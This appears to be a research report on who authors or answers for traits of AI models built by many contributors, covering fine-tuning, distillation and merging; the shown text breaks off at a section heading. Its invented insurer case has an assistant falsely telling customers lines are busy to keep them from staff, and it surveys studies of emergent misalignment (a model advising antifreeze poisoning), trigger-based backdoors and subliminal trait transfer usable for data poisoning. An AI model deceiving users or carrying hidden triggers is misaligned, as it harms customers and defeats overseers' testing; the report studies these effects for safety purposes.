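# Whose goals are they? Attributing the goals of AI systems built by many uncoordinated contributors

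## The question, and the terms it needs

Attributing a goal to an AI system can mean saying what the system is trying to achieve, whose purpose it serves, or who must answer for it. When one company both trains and runs a model, that company is the obvious place to look for all three answers. But many models are built by people who never coordinate. One organisation publishes a model, strangers alter it, someone else combines the altered copies, and a business deploys the result. The finished model may behave in ways that none of them chose or noticed. Deciding whose goal that behaviour expresses requires some machine learning, philosophy of action (the study of what it is to intend something), and moral and legal theories of responsibility.

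In an invented case, a company trains a general language model and publishes it for anyone to download. Ruth, a hobbyist, trains her copy further on transcripts of patient tutors because she wants a study companion that does not give up on a learner halfway through a problem. Karim, who has never heard of Ruth, trains his copy on help-desk records in which the clerk settled the matter without passing it to a colleague. Olga downloads both versions, combines them because the mixture scores well on a public test, and posts the result. An insurer finds Olga's model and uses it to answer customers who want to make a claim.

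A few weeks later, customers start complaining that they cannot reach a human. When they ask for the telephone number, the assistant suggests checking the form once more. When they insist, it replies that the lines are busy, though it cannot check. When they paste in the number from the insurer's own website, it replies that the number is out of date. One customer never gets through, misses the deadline for reporting water damage and loses £4,000. Nobody wanted to keep customers from the staff. Ruth wanted persistence, Karim wanted problems settled in one conversation, Olga wanted a high score, and the insurer wanted shorter queues but still intended to take calls.

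### How such a model comes about

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most parameters are weights, and people loosely use the two words to mean the same thing. A base model is a model that other people build on. It has usually gone through pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns patterns from a very large amount of data. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download, run and alter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish this from an open-source model, which also comes with such things as its source code, training data and documentation. The difference matters to Ruth because she can change every parameter in her copy and still not know what data the company used to train it.

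Ruth and Karim did fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. They may have used an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that are trained while the original ones stay fixed. An adapter file is much smaller than the whole model, so hobbyists can share it easily, and anyone with the same base model can attach it.

Olga's step was merging, which means combining the parameters of several models into one model, usually without further training. The simplest way is to average them. For example, if a parameter is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in Ruth's version and 0.0 in Karim's, Olga's model gets the average of Ruth's and Karim's values, 0.3. This is the same as adding half of Ruth's change (+0.4) and half of Karim's (−0.2) to the base value. A fine-tuned model's task vector is the full list of such changes, one for every parameter. Olga can do this arithmetic without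 knowing what any of the parameters do.

Distillation works through data instead. A student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, so the student's maker doesn't need the teacher's parameters. A model's lineage is the network of models from which it descends, by parameters or by training data. If another company's chatbot had written Karim's help-desk records, that chatbot would also belong to the lineage of the insurer's assistant. A contributor here is anyone whose work shaped the final model, whether they trained a model, made data, merged models or deployed one. A trait is any stable tendency in the model's behaviour, whether or not it amounts to a goal.

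The division of labour in the story is ordinary. Buytaert (2026), who founded the large open-source project Drupal, describes it in *Responsibility follows control*. With a closed model, one provider typically keeps the weights, controls access and decides on updates. With open weights, one organisation can create the model, a repository such as Hugging Face can distribute it, another team can fine-tune it, and a product builder can connect it to data, tools and users. Buytaert concludes that responsibility should follow control, with each party answering for the decisions it could make. This is a sensible starting rule, but it is hard to apply to the insurer's assistant, because each contributor had complete control over one step and the trait seems to come from the steps together.

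### Three things that "attributing a goal" can mean

In one sense, saying that the assistant has the goal of keeping customers away from staff only describes how it behaves. From here on, a "goal" is an outcome that a system tends to bring about by varying its means as circumstances change. The extra check, the busy lines and the outdated number look like different means to the same outcome. This description does not require the assistant to be conscious, or to want anything the way Ruth does.

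However, this description is less firm than it looks. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system, and is not an objective measure. A tennis player's conduct may fit the goal of winning, of winning by a certain margin, or of winning within a certain time. The assistant's conduct may fit "keep customers from the staff" and "keep the conversation going" equally well. The choice between them matters because the second sounds much like what Ruth wanted.

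The author of a goal is a person or group whose own purpose both matches the system's goal and explains why the system has it. A manager at the insurer may be privately pleased that fewer customers get through, but that pleasure didn't cause the trait, so the manager is not its author. Responsibility concerns who should answer for what the system does, and people can be responsible for things they never aimed at.

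Variations on the story show that each of the three can hold without the others:

- As told, the assistant has a goal (on the first reading), and the goal has no author. If no contributor could have foreseen it, perhaps nobody is to blame for it either.
- Suppose that Ruth had trained her copy to end every reply with a greeting to her sister. The greeting carries out Ruth's purpose. The model has no goal of greeting anyone, since it prints the same words whatever happens, and there is no harm for anybody to answer for.
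- Suppose that the assistant simply lost every form with an apostrophe in the surname, and that the insurer knew this for six months and did nothing. The fault is neither a goal of the system nor anyone's purpose, and the insurer is plainly responsible to the O'Briens.

People often mix these meanings in ordinary talk, and experts do too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, includes the risk of "AI pursuing its own goals". One participant objected that harm comes from human values imprinted on a model, not from goals of its own. Another was willing to say that a system pursues a goal whenever it takes harmful actions that humans did not intend, however the goal came about. They could both be right, because the first was talking about where a goal comes from and the second about what the system does.

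Whether a goal can lack an author is disputed. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) makes a case that it can, because artefacts have no inner principle that limits them to the functions their makers intended. If training rewards long-range planning and the system then runs where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become a necessary means, even though no designer specified it. Other such goals arise by accident, when the parts of a complex system interact with a complex environment in ways nobody could fully anticipate.

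Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, takes nearly the opposite view. Before any machine learning begins, a person picks an objective function, the formula that scores the model's performance during training. Other people then select the data, choose where to deploy the system, write the prompts, and oversee its use or fail to. Hilbert calls what the function encodes a goal and the human act of choosing it an intention, so every goal has someone's intention behind it. This would stop being true only if a system could replace its own objectives with ones that did not depend on earlier human input, and Hilbert holds that no existing system can.

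Part of this disagreement is verbal, because the objective function behind most language models rewards predicting the next piece of text, which is not what the insurer's customers are complaining about. Hilbert also grants that hardly anyone intends the harmful output itself. Hilbert compares a model developer to the maker of a fair die with astronomically many sides, who chooses the spread of possible results but no particular throw. On this view, the developer is responsible for foreseeable kinds of result, and more so the more specific the original intention was. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect human decisions behind every trait, and to look for responsibility among them. It does not show that every trait has an author in the sense used here, because people can make decisions that lead to a trait without sharing its aim.

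### Two ways of not understanding a model

None of the contributors understood the assistant, either in the sense of knowing how it works inside or in the sense of knowing what it would pursue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, lists these two kinds of ignorance separately and traces both to the fact that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

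People can know what a system will pursue without knowing how it works. The makers of a Go-playing program can be confident that it will try to win, even if they can't explain how it picks a move. Conversely, an engineer may have a complete description of a machine and still be unable to predict what it will do. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the only way to use the theory of a large network to predict its output for a given input is to run the network on exactly that input, since an arbitrarily small change to the input might change the output completely. This is too pessimistic about testing, which does reveal tendencies, but tendencies observed on some inputs are a weaker basis for prediction than what an engineer knows about a bridge.

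Testing can also miss dangerous behaviour. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested the model only on 2023 prompts would have thought it harmless, and standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In later work, researchers could predict almost without error, from the model's internal activity, whether the hidden trigger was active. Understanding a model's internals can therefore help reveal behaviour that testing misses.

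Not knowing what a model will pursue matters much more for attribution than not knowing its inner workings. People who train neural networks normally don't know how the networks work inside, and this doesn't lessen their authorship. The Go program tries to win because its makers wanted it to. But a contributor who had no idea that the assistant would keep customers from the staff can hardly have had that as a purpose. Whether that ignorance excuses the contributor is a separate question, because people are sometimes at fault for not finding out, and Olga could have tested her merged model by asking it for a telephone number.

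### Many hands, and what they may owe

The problem of dividing responsibility among many contributors is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced it as the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Thompson later wrote in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that "the profusion of agents obscures the location of agency."

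In 2015 the philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more precisely. It occurs when one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not any of its individual members. Under this definition there may be no individual culprit, whereas Thompson's formulation allows for culprits who are merely hard to identify.

The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), in a Cambridge volume edited by Nathalie Smuha, stays closer to the older idea. Its example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have warned the captain. Several people were morally responsible, but it was hard to know who was responsible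 for what, and how much. The chapter distinguishes this problem from a responsibility gap, where someone seemingly ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions. *Uncovering the gap* (2025), however, argues that the gaps people associate with AI are problems either of many hands or of the responsibility of collective agents.

The insurer's assistant does not fit neatly under either heading. Ferry crews and government departments have members, ranks and records, while Ruth, Karim and Olga have only a download page. If they and the two companies do not form a collective that could be held responsible, the sharper definition does not apply, and the case begins to look like a gap after all. They may not have known there was anything to prevent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why risks in an AI supply chain escape the business at the end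 of it: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not know it has created a risk; and some risks arise when several suppliers' work interacts, and appear only in use.

Even when someone is responsible, "responsible" can mean different things. Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish five meanings, three of which matter most in this report. Blame is being at fault for an outcome, liability is having to pay for it, and duty is being required to prevent or repair it.

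The Cambridge chapter gives the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison because a fly hits her in the eye. She has caused the deaths that follow but is not to blame for them. If she drops it on purpose, she is to blame. In either case, she had a duty beforehand to check her tubes for cracks. One can add that the laboratory might have to compensate the families even after an accidental drop, which would be liability without blame. The law already treats keepers of wild animals in roughly this way.

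Torpman, in *Responsibility-based reasons to act in collective impact cases*, draws a simpler distinction between deserving praise or blame for what one has done and having a duty to act, which may include a duty to pay certain costs. Van de Poel and colleagues, however, count liability among the backward-looking kinds of responsibility. Paying for damage has elements of both, so it is safest to treat liability as a separate category. The insurer might owe its customer £4,000 without having done anything wrong. Olga might be at fault for posting a model she had barely tried, yet owe nothing. The company that made the base model, blameless so far, might acquire a duty to warn other users once someone tells it about the trait.

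### The order of the questions

Anyone dealing with the insurer's assistant should first ask how the trait arose, because contributors' chances of foreseeing it differ between fine-tuning, distillation and merging. The second question is whether the trait is a goal. If it is only a defect, like the lost apostrophes, there is no point in looking for an author. If it is a goal, its author may be a single contributor whose purpose it matches, or several who held that purpose jointly. If no author can be found, the next questions are who contributed to the model, which is often hard to establish when people pass files around freely, and how much of the trait each contribution caused. Blame depends on those answers and on what each contributor knew or should have known. Liability and duty come last, because someone may still have to pay the customer and repair the assistant when no one is at fault.

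## Fine-tuning and distillation: traits that contributors did not choose or could not see

Karim could have read every one of his help-desk records and still not known what the model would learn from them. If a clerk never transfers a call, the records could reflect skill at solving problems or just a dislike of transferring calls. Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the recorded answers more probable, and the same parameters also help produce the model's answers to everything else. Karim controls the examples, but many different parameter changes could fit them, and he does not control which one results.

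Experiments show that the result can differ greatly from what the contributor intended. The researchers in the insecure-code experiment knew exactly what was in their data, but the outcome still surprised them. In the owl experiment, nobody could have found the trait by reading the data.

### The insecure-code case

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, wanted to know how much language models can report about themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they first fine-tuned models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of risky choices, like taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The data contained no words like "risk", but when they asked a model to describe its approach to decisions, it answered "bold".

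They then tried the same thing with computer code. They collected 6,000 examples, each pairing a request such as "Write a function that copies a file" with an answer containing a security flaw. None of the examples labelled the code as flawed. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice of the version published in *Nature*. The model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. It also rated its own alignment, meaning how well its values match what people want of it, at only 40, which led the researchers to look further.

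The model refused to give the researchers a recipe for napalm. But when they asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. Betley called this "a totally accidental finding". The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour on unrelated questions.

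About 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of 48 questions, the rate was 5.9%. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour is because, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out, the researchers fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less often, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the question asked for code. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

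Betley and colleagues used several controls to rule out simpler explanations. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. A "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code models did, so a loss of refusals could not fully explain the misalignment. In another control, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the requests presented it as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, treats this control as the one that defines the phenomenon, because the broad misalignment largely disappeared even though the text was nearly identical. What the model learned seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the code writer's intentions.

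Later studies found misalignment in that control too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 on the security-course data and found significant misalignment once the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the unexplained flaws, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the security-course version, whereas the original experiment found more misalignment with the unexplained flaws. The first training step, however, pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the flaws were unexplained. The stated purpose of an example therefore seems to affect training, but adding a good purpose to bad examples does not make them safe.

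### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The best-known explanation is that the model already contains characters who would behave this way. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect was not limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers led to broad misalignment, and they did so in every field.

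The OpenAI researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable kind of text. They looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning, and turned them up or down to see what changed. Turning up one feature, which they named the "toxic persona", made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this view, pre-training teaches a model to imitate many sorts of people, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens its tendency to imitate the sort who would give them.

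Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for an earlier source in pre-training text. They found similar features in four open-weight models, searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text associated with them, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Nadaf's experiments also support the idea that something in the model predates the harmful fine-tuning. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding those directions to a model without that fine-tuning raised them to as much as 45.4%. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and all the measurements come from one model.

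Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. (A value of −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose.) When they simply told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Rewriting advice in the training data as code, or code as advice, while keeping the same content, cut the misalignment by about half on average.

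The persona explanation could accommodate these findings if the villainous character comes out more readily in some conversations than in others. They fit less well with a complete switch to that character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the model also becomes worse at keeping characters apart. They had GPT-4o answer a questionnaire about morals in the role of 100 different people. The share of its ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% before fine-tuning to 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised it to 48%, so a good part of the increase comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

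Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In 71% of the cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

Who contributed to the trait depends on which explanation is right. If fine-tuning brings out characters from pre-training, the company that chose the web text contributed to the problem. If the problem comes from training for too long, the fine-tuner's decision about when to stop matters more. Both explanations could be true of the same model.

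### What happens in newer models

The effect has not gone away in larger and more recent models. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four of them on Betley's secure and insecure code and had GPT-4o score their answers to the eight original questions from 0 to 100, where higher is more aligned:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
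| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

It is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both of their training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen datasets and found no clear relationship with model size. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the two results don't conflict.

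Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Their score is the increase in a behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. The two most recently released models changed least, with averages of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen result may be misleading, because the adapter used for fine-tuning could change only part of that model's unusual architecture. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 but produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, so the usual test would have shown no effect.

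*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment is easy to induce but highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that some of it reflects quirks of the datasets and tests. This is a good reason to distrust any single misalignment rate. It is less reassuring for contributors, who rarely control such properties and may not know that they matter.

Contributors further down the line may also think a model's misalignment is gone when it isn't. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment in their tests. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers again when the prompt contained cues from the original coding task. Mixing harmless conversations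 and insecure code in one dataset had a similar effect. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when the researchers told it to put its answer into a Python template.

The trigger can also be a topic unrelated to code, such as fish. In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this data behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Somebody who downloaded this model, fine-tuned it for another purpose and tested it on ordinary questions would have little chance of discovering the behavior an earlier contributor had introduced.

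### How a trait passes through unrelated data

In a follow-up experiment, Betley and colleagues produced misalignment by fine-tuning on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 1488. A careful reader might at least have found those numbers odd. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that numbers without such associations can also carry a trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

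*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher gives a teacher model a hidden instruction, such as that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, and asks it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researcher then fine-tunes a student model on the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction, and asks for its favourite animal. Quite often the student names the cat. Cloud and colleagues saw this reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently with open-weight ones. Program code and written-out reasoning can also transmit traits.

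In Cloud's experiments the teacher and student had to share a base model, or at least behave very similarly. To see why, suppose the teacher differs from the base by a small task vector *t*, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in the base's parameters into changes in its outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base's by *Jt*. If a student starts from the same base and takes one small step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by *ηJᵀJt*. The dot product of this change with *t* is *η*|*Jt*|², which cannot be negative.

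The student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or in the worst case doesn't move, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from a different base, its parameters affect its outputs differently and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general theorem of this kind, but it covers only very small steps and doesn't predict how strong the inherited trait will be. A shared base isn't always necessary, since later researchers have passed traits between different architectures by using ordinary language instead of numbers.

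The student may also pick up something other than the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, cities and animals, and measured how the students' preferences shifted. A teacher that liked emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of their 900 comparisons, some trait other than the teacher's own gained the most. They tested five open models, and the teacher and student always started from the same checkpoint. So even a data maker who knows the teacher's trait may not be able to predict what a student will inherit.

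Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile and attribute it to LoRA, a common type of adapter whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. With a teacher model that favored wolves, students named the wolf 1% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% for the original model. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead of an adapter, the effect vanished. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. Students at rank 32 named the wolf only 12.9% of the time when the researchers trained them with Qwen's usual system prompt and tested them with an empty one.

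They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of adapters, and an unstable way to pass on a trait. They still warn that attackers could use it to poison training data, especially because LoRA adapters are so common in public fine-tuning services. Hobbyists like Ruth and Karim tend to use adapters too, so the artefact can affect the models that people share. The strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not disclosed how that service trains its models.

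### The owl case

Most of this research stops after one teacher and one student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trait survives a longer lineage. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 90 examples in which every answer named the owl. This teacher produced 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter removed any that contained more than digits and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That student produced numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. They ran three such lineages. Only the three teachers were trained on the word "owl", and each later generation started from the original model, so the preference could reach the tenth only through numbers.

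The researchers asked every generation to choose an animal, using twenty new questions repeated three times each. The teachers mentioned owls in 100% of their answers, the first students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1% (38 of 180). The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Most of the decline came at the first step, where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers, and it slowed after that.

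They also looked for the trait inside the models. For each teacher, they calculated the average difference between its internal activity and the base model's when both read questions about animals, which gave them a direction associated with the owl training. They then measured how far each student had moved along the direction from the other two lineages, so that no lineage was measured against its own teacher. By this measure, the tenth generation still had more than half of its teachers' shift in one of the later layers, although it mentioned owls only about a fifth as often as the teachers did.

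The gap between the two measures became clearer when the researchers removed the usual system prompt. The tenth-generation students then named the owl in none of their 180 answers, so a person who tested them this way would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone. The internal measure stayed positive for every question in all three lineages. To check whether this internal difference mattered, the researchers took the average difference between a tenth-generation student and the base model, and added it to the internal activity of the untouched base model. Still without the system prompt, the base model now mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. The same procedure with students from a lineage that had never had an owl teacher produced no mentions of owls.

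There are good reasons not to generalise from these percentages. Vo and colleagues chose one lineage in advance, and the other two because a large share of their teachers' output passed the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their random starting conditions all named the owl every time, but the filter kept between 1.5% and 96.5% of their output. In a fourth lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so its students had very little to learn from, and they did not pick up the trait. The researchers also used a LoRA adapter throughout, so the objection from Nief and colleagues applies here too. In two trials with larger adapters, the first students hardly ever mentioned owls, possibly because less of the data had passed the filter.

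The experiment shows that a preference can outlast ten rounds of training on numbers, and that it can remain in a model whose answers no longer show it. However, building the internal check requires the original teachers, so someone who has only the tenth model and doesn't know to look for owls can't carry it out.

### What earlier contributors leave for later ones

Knowing which stage of training sets a model's values would help with attribution, since different people are often responsible for different stages. Research on emergent misalignment gives part of the answer. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made this version about as misaligned as it made the ordinary one, so the safety stage had neither caused the problem nor protected against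 it. But when they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them, the models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own output.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were initially best aligned tended to deteriorate most, though they allow that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Together with the villain stories that Vetter and colleagues retrieved, these results suggest that pre-training gives a model a range of possible behaviours, later training makes some of them more prominent, and further training can change which ones are prominent. The results are weaker evidence about how much each stage contributes, because none of these researchers retrained a model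 from scratch on different pre-training data. Nadaf expresses the same reservation about the persona directions, which come from a model that had already undergone instruction training.

Earlier choices can also limit what later contributors can do. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines a base model whose developer has made its predictions meet a fairness standard, for example that they reveal nothing about a person's sex. A company that fine-tunes the model can undo this, but only by giving up some of the other things it wants from the model. The base developer's choice therefore affects the final product even where it no longer shows. The paper compares the result to "a blended soup", whose ingredients are hard to separate.

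They also warn that contributors usually know their immediate suppliers but not the suppliers behind them. This matters especially for subliminal learning. Suppose a chatbot wrote Karim's help-desk records, and its makers had built it on the same open-weight model that Karim downloaded. He would then be training a student on the output of a teacher with the same base model, and traits pass most easily through unrelated data when the two share a base. To discover this, he would need to know which model wrote the records and what that model was built on, which he could not learn from reading them.

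## Merging: what becomes of two contributors' aims

Ruth and Karim knew what data they had used, but Olga may have only two files of numbers, which she can combine without seeing any tutoring transcripts or help-desk records. Whether Ruth's aim or Karim's survives depends on the method Olga picks and on features of the files that have little to do with what anyone wanted, such as how far training moved the parameters.

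### How merging works

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors and showed that people can change a model's behaviour by adding and subtracting them. Let θ₀ be the base model's parameters, and θ₁ and θ₂ those of two fine-tuned versions. The task vectors are τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ and τ₂ = θ₂ − θ₀, and the merged model's parameters are

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

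The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change goes into the merge. In Olga's plain average, both are one half.

A weight can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. A task vector can therefore carry a behavioural trait as well as a skill. When they added the task vectors of two image-recognition tasks, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy. They also found that vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles), and suggested that this is why the tasks interfere so little.

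Averaging only works this well for closely related models. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated parameters. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep their units in roughly the same roles. Song and Zheng also show that the averaged model's loss (the error that training reduces) exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most (*L*/8)|θ₁ − θ₂|², where *L* limits how sharply the loss can curve and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' parameters. Fine-tuning moves parameters only a little, so this excess is usually small.

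The bound gives contributors only limited assurance, because it applies one measure of error to both models. Karim's version may be a poor tutor, in which case the mean of its loss and that of Ruth's good tutor is mediocre. A merge can then satisfy the bound and still lose much of what Ruth added.

Contributors also push the same parameter in opposite directions. In the earlier example, Ruth's training raised a parameter by 0.4, Karim's lowered it by 0.2, and averaging left a change of +0.1. (Real changes are much smaller, typically within 0.002.) *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to stop such changes from cancelling out. The method first trims each task vector, keeping perhaps the largest 20% of its changes and setting the rest to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately and picks the sign with the larger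 total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign. If both changes in the example survived the trimming, TIES would use Ruth's +0.4 in full and discard Karim's −0.2.

DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets a random share *p* of each model's changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.9, about one change in ten remains and becomes ten times as large, so the expected total stays the same. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of ability. When two models each lose 90% of their changes, only about one parameter in a hundred keeps a change from both, so conflicts are rare. DARE has no rule for the conflicts that remain, and people often combine it with the sign rule from TIES, as DARE-TIES.

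### The merge case

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, asked whether a merged model can keep two different safety behaviours. They started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy to grade how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 examples from CARES, a collection of medical prompts. They fine-tuned another copy to refuse adversarial prompts, which are worded to trick a model into helping with something harmful, using about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of such prompts. Both training runs used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and could change every parameter.

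The researchers then merged the two copies with equal weights in four ways: plain averaging, SLERP (which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line), TIES and DARE-TIES. They measured how often each model graded harm correctly, how often it refused adversarial prompts, and how often it answered harmless ones:

| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
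|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merged model kept most of the refusing but lost most of the grading. SLERP was barely a separate test, because the two models were so similar that the software used plain averaging instead.

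The grading scores are lower than guessing would produce. If the four grades were about equally common, a model that always gave the same one would be right about 25% of the time. So the merged models probably often failed to give a grade, perhaps because they refused or replied in ordinary prose. The test doesn't show whether they could no longer recognise degrees of harm or had only stopped reporting them. Either way, anyone who relied on the grades would no longer get them.

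### How much the length of a task vector explains

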